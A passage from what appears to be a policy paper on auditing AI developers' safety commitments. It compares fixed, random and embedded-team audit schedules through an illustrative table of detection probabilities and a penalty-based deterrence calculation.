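Brundage and colleagues combine yearly or half-yearly reviews of governance with audits after major events and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This requires few people, but much of it depends on the developer reporting events and the monitoring software working. Charnock and colleagues instead rely on permanent evaluators, which reduces dependence on the developer's reports but makes the evaluators' integrity more important. Neither group's near-term recommendations include random visits by a separate auditor.

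The table gives an example of what such visits could add, showing the chance of exposing each of three violations. It assumes that the detection probability is 0.5 and that visiting auditors have an integrity of 0.8, drawn afresh for each visit. An embedded team checks any given commitment at random times, once a month on average, and is either always honest or never honest. The first violation leaves evidence all year. The second lasts two months, and the developer can hide it before any visit it knows about. The third lasts a week and leaves no trace, and the developer avoids the weeks of known visits.

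| Schedule | All year | Two months | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed visits a year | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Four random visits a year on average | 80% | 23% | 3% |
| One fixed visit and three random ones | 82% | 18% | 2% |
| Embedded team, integrity 0.8 | 80% | 51% | 9% |
| Embedded team, integrity 0.5 | 50% | 32% | 5% |
| Embedded team, integrity 0.5, with one fixed and two random outside visits | 86% | 40% | 7% |

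An embedded team whose integrity has fallen to 0.5 is still better than visitors at finding brief, two-month violations, but much worse at finding lasting ones. Adding three outside visits a year makes up for all of the lost detection of lasting violations, but less than half of the lost detection of brief ones. The visits help only if the visitors don't share the embedded team's reasons for staying silent, so the visitors should come from a different organisation that the developer neither chooses nor pays.

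With a penalty of 100, a violation worth 20 stops being profitable once the chance of exposure reaches 20 per cent. Four fixed visits deter only the violation that lasts all year, while four random visits also narrowly deter the two-month violation. If a short-staffed auditor makes only two of the random visits, the chance of exposing the two-month violation falls to 12 per cent, which is too low to deter it. Replacing one of the four random visits with a fixed one also lowers the chance too far, to 18 per cent. A regulator that must have a fixed yearly audit, as in Illinois, should therefore add random visits to it instead of taking them out of the same small budget.

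Triggered audits aren't in the table because their value depends on who notices the triggering event. An audit after every public release would work like another fixed visit, since the developer chooses the release date and can prepare. An audit after outsiders discover an incident would be much harder to prepare for, but it might come too late to prevent the harm.

None of these schedules deters the one-week violation. Even an embedded team that was certain to be honest would have to check the commitment about once every 16 days, almost twice as often as in the example, to have a 20 per cent chance of exposing the violation. Where a tamper-evident log is possible, it is a cheaper solution. A week-long violation then leaves evidence all year, so even four fixed visits have an 87 per cent chance of exposing it.
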